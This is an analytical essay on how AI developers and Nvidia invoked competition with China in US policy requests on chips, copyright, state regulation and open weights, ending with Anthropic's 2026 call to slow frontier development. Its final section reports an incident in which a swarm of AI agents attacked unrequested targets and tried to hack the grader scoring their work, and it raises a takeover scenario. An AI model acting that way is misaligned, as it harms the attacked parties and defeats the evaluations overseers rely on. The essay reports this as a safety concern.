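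OpenAI used the most commercial language in its section on export controls, which also refers to China ten times. It proposed that the government calculate a "Total Addressable Market", meaning the whole world minus China and its few allies, and a "Serviceable Addressable Market" of countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails". Companies use these terms in pitches to investors to show how much they might sell. OpenAI asked for a foreign policy organised around market share, in which selling more American AI and beating China are the same thing. Someone could sincerely hold that view, and David Sacks defined victory in much the same way. But if winning means market share, a government can't use the idea of a national race to identify when the country's interest differs from the seller's.

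Google used national security as an argument against domestic competitors. In its section on procurement, it asked the government to act against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" and to rely less on "legacy" technologies, many of which it said "pose an unacceptable national security risk". It didn't name the suppliers, but it competes with Microsoft and Amazon for government cloud contracts, so the request would help it commercially whether or not the older systems are insecure.

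Counting mentions of China misses other ways the companies described AI as a competition between countries. Anthropic never mentioned China in its section on energy, but it warned that "authoritarian regimes" were courting American AI companies with cheap power, and cited articles about the Middle East. Google, which hardly mentioned China, still wrote of a "race for global AI leadership".

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the government different things. OpenAI proposed that companies could voluntarily let the government test their models in return for federal relief from state laws. Meyer (2025) points out in the Fortune article *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best* that most leading companies, including OpenAI, had already promised this under President Biden. Anthropic wrote that "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test their systems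 if there is evidence of critical national security risks. That is closer to a statement against interest, so it is slightly better evidence of what the company believes. However, the rule would burden Anthropic little, because it already ran such tests and its competitors would be bound too.

### How OpenAI linked copyright to China

US law allows people to use copyrighted works without permission when the use is "fair", which courts decide case by case. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, and several copyright owners had sued OpenAI and other developers. If courts rule that training is not fair use, developers could have to pay licence fees or damages.

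OpenAI first made a legal case for fair use. It said its models learn patterns from existing works and do not reproduce them for the public, so training creates something new "without eroding the commercial value" of the originals. It mentioned in passing that "recent events in the PRC" made fair use even more critical to American leadership. It then made an economic case, arguing that fair use is largely why America has so many AI start-ups and research breakthroughs. In the European Union, it said, copyright owners can opt out of having their works used, which makes the supply of data less predictable and hurts small companies most.

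OpenAI argued that applying fair use to AI is "a matter of national security". It said DeepSeek's progress showed that America's lead was not guaranteed. Given the Chinese state's support for critical industries, it saw "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to data, including copyrighted data. If they have that access and American companies lack fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses". In the covering letter, Lehane called China's advantage "copyright arbitrage". He argued that China would ignore other countries' copyright rules, so strict rules would handicap American developers while doing little to protect copyright owners.

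OpenAI offered no evidence about Chinese developers' access to data beyond this general point about state support, though the premise is plausible. The step from losing fair use to losing access is weaker. An American company without fair use would have to pay more, but it could still license works whose owners are willing to sell. Google described the problem more precisely, as "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data holders. Negotiating with the owners of millions of web pages may be so impractical that a developer required to pay would in effect have no access. For a newspaper's archive or a publisher's catalogue, however, a developer can negotiate with one owner.

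It also isn't clear that access to data would decide the race. Lehane wrote that China "likely has access to all the same data", yet in the same letter he rated DeepSeek's R1 as at best on par with several American models. That doesn't refute him, since American developers had also been training on copyrighted works and nobody knows how they would do without them. But OpenAI itself described a model's intelligence as depending on all the resources used to train and run it, which include computing power as well as data, so a shortage of data could slow American developers without ending the contest.

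The argument would also justify much more than OpenAI asked for. Chinese developers could ignore American privacy law just as easily, but that alone wouldn't justify letting American companies ignore it. And if training data really is a matter of national survival, the government could pay for the licences, as it pays for other things it needs for defence. Competition with China gives the country a reason to want its developers to have the data, but that isn't a reason for authors and publishers to bear the cost.

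OpenAI's requests were mild compared with its dramatic premise, and none called for a new statute. It asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, to assess how much data American developers can get, to release more government data, and to monitor lawsuits and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk". The last request would probably have helped developers most, because it would put the government on their side in court.

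Google wanted much the same protection and didn't mention China. It applied the scientific frame to a commercial need, saying that exceptions for training had unlocked "scientific and social advances" and giving the example of AI that searches scientific papers for new hypotheses. Meta asked Trump to declare training on copyrighted data fair use by executive order, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. A developer could therefore make the copyright request, even an ambitious version of it, on grounds other than China, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere about China.

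Many members of the public answered the same question by calling the practice theft. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses that contained no detailed policy proposals but strongly opposed the direction of AI development. Their dominant theme was that AI relies on the unethical use of creative works. For these respondents, the dispute is between artists and AI companies, and China has no obvious place in it.

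### What the Harvard study can show

Carvão and colleagues asked what the industry wanted and whether it spoke with one voice. They sorted responses into six categories, which Carvão had developed with other co-authors in an earlier paper:

- Accelerationists want speed and few rules.
- Responsible AI advocates stress fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Open AI innovators favour open models and shared data.
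- Safety advocates worry about catastrophic risks.
- Supporters of public interest AI emphasise civil liberties and equal access.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition between countries.

They read 45 responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from the venture capital industry, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and eleven from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. For the full set, they used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to give each response a main and a second category, and to discard 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from small ones (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 from everyone else.

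They found that nearly all the companies agreed on American leadership but disagreed on how to secure it. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards acceleration, while older business suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft leaned towards responsible AI. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. The companies were generally silent about safety, with the notable exception of Anthropic, and few fitted the public interest category. Civil society groups put more weight on rights, accountability and redress, and tended to welcome state laws that the companies wanted to override.

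The instructions to the model are a problem for studying how companies describe their competition. Carvão and colleagues listed "compete with China" and "maintain global dominance" as typical accelerationist phrases, but they also told the model to classify talk of a global AI race, export controls or "technological dominance" as the view of a national security hawk. A company that argued for deregulation to beat China fits both descriptions. The model could give it both labels, which reduces the problem, but which one came first might depend on small differences in wording. None of the categories covers a plainly commercial description of the competition, either.

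In their discussion, Carvão and colleagues list OpenAI as an accelerationist and name Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft as the national security hawks. Yet by the rule they gave the model, OpenAI should be among the hawks, because it referred to China six times as often as Anthropic, proposed a worldwide ban on Huawei chips and devoted a section to export controls.

Some of the study's interpretations are also doubtful. It reports that Amazon sees open models as a security risk, but one passage it quotes in support is only about how AI could "enhance cyber defense".

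Before the main run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99 percent of institution types and about 85 percent of categories, so the sorting was fairly consistent, though two models can make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues corrected a few errors by hand but don't report checking the results against a sample that people labelled independently. They also rewrote the prompt after comparing the models, so the 85 percent figure doesn't apply to the final version.

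The large total also makes the figures for companies look more precise than they are. With only 16 large technology companies, moving one to another category changes a share by more than six percentage points. The 16 include Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin, whose main business is not developing large AI models. The classification of thousands of individual comments is useful for comparing companies with the public, but it isn't the "representative snapshot" that the paper calls it, because people chose whether to comment. The 45 close readings are more useful than the machine count for understanding developers' own reasons.

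### What the Action Plan granted

The White House published the plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (copy posted by Ernest Chiang). Developers got much, but not all, of what they had requested.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | All six companies | Granted: new exemptions from environmental review and possibly a nationwide permit |
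| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon | Partly: less federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules |
| Federal work on testing models | Anthropic, Amazon, Google, OpenAI | Granted: guidelines and research through NIST |
| Support for open models | Meta at length, OpenAI briefly | Granted |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing |
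| Changes to export controls | Anthropic for tighter limits; OpenAI, Google and Meta for various kinds of relief | Stronger enforcement |

Dinesh compared the plan with the companies' requests as part of a study of 36 comments that AI companies had made on federal proposals. He concluded that the companies had shaped the plan, and that the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence". He reasoned that the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when an agency makes binding rules, and the Action Plan is a statement of policy. Even an agency that reads every comment may already have decided to do what the comments ask.

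Matching details are better evidence of influence than general agreement. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under a section of the Clean Water Act, and the White House committed to exploring exactly that. OpenAI had proposed "categorical exclusions" from the National Environmental Policy Act, and the plan contains new exclusions for data centres. Officials are unlikely to have arrived at all of this independently, but they could have heard the ideas in meetings or from trade associations rather than through public comments, which are a small part of lobbying. By Dinesh's figures, Meta has spent $90.9 million on lobbying the federal government since 2020, Amazon $84.5 million and Google $58.2 million, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic.

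Two of Dinesh's other examples are weak. He attributes the plan's support for open models largely to Meta, on the grounds that no other leading AI company discussed the subject. But OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and said that making open models readily available abroad would strengthen America's advantage. Dinesh also presents stronger export enforcement as a defeat for the industry, because Google, OpenAI and Meta had opposed it, but the industry at least partly wanted it. Those three companies had opposed the breadth of the controls. Google asked the government to give the agency that enforces them adequate resources and to step up efforts against smuggling, and Anthropic asked for more funding for the same agency.

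Under the plan, a state can keep its AI law if it is willing to lose some federal money, so Dinesh goes too far in writing that the plan works in practice as federal pre-emption. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that real pre-emption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House couldn't have granted this request in full.

The administration also did things that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not asked for in their submissions. It ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. One of the three executive orders that Trump issued with the plan required agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" language models, according to lawyers at another firm (Cooper, Klapper and colleagues, *Trump Administration Releases AI Action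 Plan and Three Executive Orders*). The companies had little reason to want this order, since they might have to prove that their models were neutral. Because the administration had so many aims of its own, it would probably have favoured deregulation and new power stations even if developers had not written to it.

Citing competition with China didn't reliably get companies what they asked for. OpenAI linked its copyright request to national survival more closely than any other request, but Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan does not address copyright in training. Anthropic and Google asked for faster permits without mentioning China and got them. These are only a few cases, and some requests were harder to grant than others. The administration could speed up federal permits itself, while fair use was before the courts and creative industries were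 fighting hard over it. Still, whether a request suited the government's plans and powers seems to have mattered more than how often the company mentioned China.

### Did the White House choose the frame?

The companies wrote about American dominance because the government had asked how to sustain it. OpenAI put a quotation from Trump's executive order at the top of its letter, Google quoted the same order in its second paragraph, and Anthropic endorsed America's "dominance and leadership" in its first sentence. Anyone who wants something from a government office will use that office's language, so the general talk of leadership in these submissions is almost useless as evidence of what the companies believe.

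The White House named no rival country in the summary of its request that NITRD published, which left companies a good deal of choice in how to describe the competition. Google discussed energy, copyright, state laws and export controls without mentioning China in connection with any of them. Abiri quotes OpenAI on a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google on a "global AI competition" as examples of companies repeating the same rhetoric. Both companies used competition to argue for lighter regulation, but only OpenAI built its case around China.

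Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and datasets, answered mostly in the scientific frame. *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), the company's summary of its response, stresses the "fundamental role that open AI systems and open science play" in making the technology better and more secure. The White House set the subject, but companies chose their own reasons. Hugging Face's description suits its business, just as OpenAI's suits a company that wants to sell American AI abroad.

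The companies may have made different guesses about what would please the administration. Its hostility to the Chinese government was well known, and OpenAI may have decided to appeal to it more openly than Google did. If so, the counts measure lobbying tactics more than belief. The submissions can't rule this out, because either kind of difference would produce the same documents.

The companies repeated their request for electricity elsewhere with a different argument. In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not compare American and Chinese power generation. By October, OpenAI's Lehane was writing to the same office about an "electron gap" with China. In a separate paper on energy, Anthropic used much the same comparison, of new generating capacity, to introduce its proposals for faster permits. The comparison is accurate and relevant, and it may well have convinced the people who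 used it. But both companies wanted the power and the permits before they made the comparison, so it can't be the whole reason they asked.

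## Chip sales, regulation and open models: one national argument, opposite requests

Google and OpenAI asked for the same copyright protection, but only OpenAI tied it to beating China. Companies have also made opposite requests of the government while each saying that its own would keep America ahead. They have done this over chip exports, state regulation and, less clearly, open weights. They agree on the goal, so their requests differ because of their other premises, some of which concern their own markets.

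### Chips: Anthropic against Nvidia

The fullest case for export controls is the one that Amodei made in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a week after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had come close to American models at a much lower cost, which some people took as proof that chip limits were pointless. Amodei argued that the limits now mattered more:

1. Companies get more capable models by spending more on training. When a new technique makes training cheaper, they put the savings into a smarter model, so they go on wanting more chips.
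2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Amodei thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China can't make enough good ones itself, and smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but hardly a hundred billion, so well-enforced controls can keep China from getting them.
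4. If China gets the chips anyway, it could direct more talent and money to military uses than the United States does and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead.
5. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will have such AI. They could use it to build better AI still, and so might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Amodei hedged the last step, saying only that a lasting lead was possible. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what democracies might do with such a lead. Under this "entente strategy", according to Transformer, allied countries would scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies.

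Nvidia wants to sell. Its vice president of government affairs, Finkle, in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided ‘AI Diffusion’ Rule*, complained that the rule of January 2025 covered technology already found in gaming PCs and would weaken American competitiveness. A later company statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*, supplies the rest of the argument:

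1. AI is advancing around the world with or without American technology.
2. Foreign companies that can't get American chips will buy from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer.
3. Six million developers build on Nvidia's platforms. If they move to a competitor, it will be "almost impossible" to get them back.
4. America therefore leads by having the world use its technology, and a ban on sales gives that position away.

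The third and fourth steps of Amodei's argument are about what China can manufacture and what its government would do with powerful AI. The first two are forecasts about his own industry, and investors in Anthropic are betting on them, because a company that spends billions on training needs that spending to keep paying off. Nvidia's only real premise about China is that Huawei can take Nvidia's place. Its argument depends most on its third premise, which is about Nvidia's customers. If developers moved to Huawei, Nvidia would lose first, and the United States would lose only to the extent that it needs Nvidia to dominate the market.

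Whether foreign buyers could soon switch to Huawei's AI chips is a factual question that could be settled. In an article Amodei has quoted, he and Matt Pottinger, who served in the first Trump administration, wrote that there was no noteworthy cluster of these chips outside China and that Huawei might not be able to meet demand even at home. If that is still true, foreign buyers can't switch soon, whatever Washington does. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, since a ban gives Huawei guaranteed customers and a reason to improve. Which period matters depends on whether Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027 is right.

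Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used China's progress to argue for selling more. PC Gamer's *China is right behind us* quotes him telling Bloomberg that "we need to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world". Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same progress.

Amodei and Anthropic have both used DeepSeek to defend chip controls, but in different ways. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies", so its success didn't show that controls had failed. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) cited DeepSeek as proof that controls work, because Chinese companies openly called chip restrictions their main constraint. Both statements could be true. DeepSeek seems to have got many of its chips before the rules tightened, and Amodei expected the gap to widen with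 the next generation. But Anthropic would apparently have drawn the same conclusion whether DeepSeek did well or badly, so DeepSeek's results aren't a very good test of that conclusion. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* gives each side some support: the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and Chinese developers adjusted with more efficient models and software.

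Amodei also said he didn't see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. He called them "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology" but thought they were beholden to an authoritarian government. He wanted China to have AI's benefits in science and medicine, but not to gain military dominance from it. A chip ban would restrict both civilian and military uses, because the same chips train both kinds of system.

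#### The quarrel over smuggling

In its April submission to the Commerce Department, Anthropic asked for a lower threshold on the chips that countries in the middle tier of the diffusion rule could buy without a licence, which was the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and more chips for middle-tier countries that signed agreements to prevent smuggling. A month earlier it had asked the White House to close the "loophole" that let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, to China, as Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported.

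To show that smuggling was serious, Anthropic cited cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars and said that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and said that American firms should "focus on innovation", according to Fortune. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* describes Nvidia's response as an accusation that Anthropic was using policy to suppress competition.

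The tales had a basis. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* traces them to a woman caught entering China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly, and to two people whom Hong Kong customs officers arrested in 2023 with 70 high-end display cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. Intel's processors are not AI chips, though, so the false-belly case is weak evidence about the trade Anthropic wanted to stop. Nvidia's larger suggestion, that machines so big and delicate are hard to smuggle, is less convincing now that Huang has said he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He told a Senate hearing this on 3 December 2026, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

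Nvidia's interest in the dispute is obvious. Anthropic's is less direct, because controls keep Chinese competitors short of computing power and may leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic also wrote that the diffusion rule would ensure that the building of AI infrastructure "happens in America by American firms", which is a commercial aim stated in national terms. But Anthropic also quarrelled publicly with a company whose chips it needs, which was not a great sacrifice but was more than most of the companies in these disputes gave up.

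Nvidia has mostly got its way. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the diffusion rule. Competing factions inside the administration disagreed at the time about a replacement (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Rendall and colleagues point to repeated loosening of this kind. A government that believed Amodei's five steps would probably not have allowed those sales, so the people in Washington who talk most about winning evidently don't all mean the kind of race he describes.

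Amodei has since called for a slower pace at the frontier, and his argument for export controls has to fit with that too. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two stories about AI, one calling for slowing down to keep control and the other for speeding up to beat China, and finds it odd that many big players want to believe both. For Amodei, export controls could reconcile them, because a developer with a secure lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Nvidia's idea of winning doesn't include using a lead this way.

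### State laws and campaign money

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them.

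The warning assumes that rules slow developers down, which Abiri disputes, and that Chinese developers face no similar burden. David Sacks relied on the second assumption when he praised Trump for cancelling Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But Rijul Gupta, an executive at the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, told the Senate nearly the opposite. He warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", arguing that a state-driven approach harms the public. If Gupta is right that China regulates heavily, American rules are less of a handicap than Sacks supposed.

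Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, says that policymakers in Washington start out in favour of regulating AI but, once he brings up China, say that "we need to beat the Chinese", Responsible Statecraft reports. He has also written that a Chinese victory is the single greatest risk of AI. The argument wasn't new. According to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 hearing included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the industry used the same reasoning against privacy and antitrust bills.

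After SB 1047, the industry sought federal pre-emption of state AI laws so that it would not have to fight each state separately. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Its head, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums). Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also set up two super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in other states.

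A related nonprofit, Build American AI, spread warnings about China, according to a Wired investigation. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, retold the story to its own readers. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper isn't a neutral source, but its coverage shows one downside of the campaign, which is that Chinese readers, too, now hear that companies pay to spread fear of China in America.

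Competition with China is less closely linked to pre-emption of state laws than to speed. Fifty different sets of rules are a nuisance for a company even if it has no foreign rival, and a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. The complaint about a patchwork is therefore a reason to want uniform rules, rather than the light rules that competition with China is a reason to want. A campaign that uses both arguments in one sentence can make pre-emption without any federal standard sound like a matter of defence.

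Developers have also used the national argument to ask for rules. When the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called transparency standards for AI development, along with strict export controls, crucial for "securing American AI leadership". Altman took a middle position before the Senate in May 2025, asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in Abiri).

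The campaign's results have been poor so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done badly and pro-safety groups well, though it doubted that AI had decided many votes. Arguments about China may change minds in private meetings, as Andreessen found, but do little to persuade senators or voters who worry about jobs and children.

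### Open weights: Meta, Amazon and Ergo

Meta asked in March 2025 for no export controls on open models, arguing that otherwise Chinese companies would set the world's standard. This is Nvidia's argument applied to software, that developers abroad will build on whatever good model is free, and if it isn't American it will be Chinese. Meta leaves unstated that it earns its money from advertising and so loses little by giving a model away, while companies that charge for access lose customers to a free model.

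Anthropic, which charges for its models, asked the same office for tighter limits on some model weights. The two requests did not directly conflict, because the diffusion rule covered the weights of certain closed models and exempted published ones. The reasons behind them still conflict, since Anthropic wants to keep powerful weights from the adversary and a published model is available to everyone, including the Chinese army. Open weights are also harder to defend on national grounds than chip sales. Nvidia gets paid for its chips and the government can stop the next shipment, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

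On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

This is a reversal only if the Harvard study was right that Amazon saw open models as a security risk in March 2025. That is a doubtful reading of Amazon's submission, and the company's other requests that month are all compatible with releasing an open model. Without a clear statement from Amazon against open weights, Ergo is better evidence of what the company now wants to sell than of a change in its position.

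Amazon probably wants to sell computing. It rents out data centres, so it can profit from a free model whenever a customer runs that model on its machines. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, a closed developer that argues for guarding weights. With Ergo, it has also put money into the idea that America wins by giving weights away, so it doesn't need either side of the national argument to prevail.

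### Who gains from the race narrative?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026) make the most detailed case against the industry in *When the Chips are Down*. They find that companies have mostly used the race narrative to make requests that would profit them if granted, with Anthropic as an exception. Liu's companion article for Transformer draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress, government contracts and political donations.

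The history it tells begins with China's 2017 plan and technology companies' first use of China as an argument against regulation. Companies then invoked China in arguments about defence. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and the software company Palantir pressed the same point. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and over the same period Scale won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Under Biden, officials used the narrative to support chip controls, and after ChatGPT's release they increasingly spoke of a race to AGI whose winner would gain lasting dominance. In 2025 the Trump administration kept the race narrative but reversed the policy, seeking fewer rules at home and the widest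 possible sale of American technology.

The many examples are real, but they were chosen because a company mentioned China. This leaves out occasions when companies asked for the same things on other grounds, as Google did in March 2025. Not all of the examples are about developers, either. Palantir and Scale sell to the military and Andreessen Horowitz invests, and each stood to gain more directly from a frightened Congress than a developer such as Google DeepMind did. It is unsurprising that defence contractors talk about foreign enemies, and they did so before language models existed.

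The exception for Anthropic deserves a second look because of Transformer's funding. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the Tarbell Center. Liu is a resident journalist at Tarbell, and Hashim edits Transformer. The article discloses this funding and the foundation's close links with Anthropic, which the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined in 2025. But it also covers the foundation's own influence, naming CSET and RAND, two research organisations it supported, among those that shaped Biden's chip policy. The exception can also be defended on the merits, since the evidence suggests that Anthropic has less to gain from a chip ban than Nvidia has from a chip sale, though it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

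*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted statements from about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests, a belief Leach calls "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

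Leach says that senators adopted this theme after industry representatives had laid it out, but the quotations don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing. Dally and Gupta, the two witnesses Leach quotes on foreign competition or Chinese rules, testified at the third and the fifth. The statements quoted from industry witnesses at the first hearing are about innovation and small companies and don't mention China. Coons may have picked up the idea from lobbyists long before, or equally from intelligence briefings or the newspaper. Leach shows well that senators and executives shared a vocabulary, but not which group learned it from the other.

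### The case that the rivalry is real

A rivalry can exist no matter who profits from mentioning it. Arms makers profited from warnings about Nazi Germany, and the warnings were right. To disprove the claim that countries are competing over AI, a critic needs evidence about China, and the finances of Meta or Nvidia don't provide it.

Officials promoted the description too. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed at a hearing in May 2025 that America had to beat China. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that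 by June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were warning that China was eroding America's lead.

Politicians have their own reasons to sound tough on China, and companies lobby them, but these pressures don't easily explain what Biden's officials said in private. Axios reporters, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote that "every background conversation" with the president's senior team came back to China, and that officials were blunter in private than in public. People who are only performing are usually blunter in public. The officials also acted on their views in 2022, when they cut American chipmakers off from a large market. Transformer traces that policy partly to a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and to a small circle of researchers worried about catastrophic risk, though the origin of the idea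 doesn't settle whether it is true.

Nvidia and Anthropic both appeal to China, which could count in favour of describing the competition as one between countries. Each had good reason to attack the other's premises. Nvidia disputed the smuggling stories, and Anthropic's chief executive disputed Huawei's strength, but neither denied that China is a serious competitor. This is weak support, because officials in Washington would have stopped listening to either company if it had denied that.

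Chinese models are close behind the strongest closed American ones. In January 2025 Amodei, who had no wish to praise DeepSeek, said its V3 model performed close to American models that were seven to ten months older. *The Great AI Game*, published in July 2026 by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, finds that open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months. In December 2026 Ergo, which Amazon launched as an American alternative to Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored below Kimi on two coding tests.

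Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, offers a reason a lead of months might matter. He thinks the contest will decide whether AI serves "systems that restrain power" or systems that concentrate it. In his view, China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government that can mobilise both, while America's advantage in computing power keeps it ahead. His argument does not depend on China wanting to build AGI.

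In an earlier paper that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh answers that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies, "being run against each other". According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers also compete in other ways. Ó hÉigeartaigh may well be right about AGI, but a country can lose ground to a rival that has a different goal, and the evidence shows that Chinese models are close in quality to American ones, whatever China's government intends.

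Each side can use this narrow lead to support its position. Supporters of chip controls can say that a lead of a few months is too small to give up, and Nvidia can say that the controls achieve little if the lead is still this small after four years. A developer can argue that it can't spare even weeks for safety testing. Its critics can reply that skipping the tests gains very little time if Chinese laboratories reproduce each advance within months anyway.

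## Anthropic in 2026: what it told the public, the Pentagon and investors

In 2026 Anthropic argued that developers should give up some speed for safety, but insisted that the United States stay ahead of China. That year it also fell out with the Pentagon and sold shares to the public for the first time, so its executives had to explain themselves to citizens, officials and investors within a few months.

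### The public: slow down, but stay ahead

In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It wrote that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power, thanks to their own innovation and to export controls, and that their main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage". The paper describes a competition between political systems, in which Anthropic's American competitors are on its own side.

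A few weeks later, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the post came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good.

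In September, Amodei (2026) dropped the tentative tone and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

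He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are much better subjects, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

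1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they will need government support.
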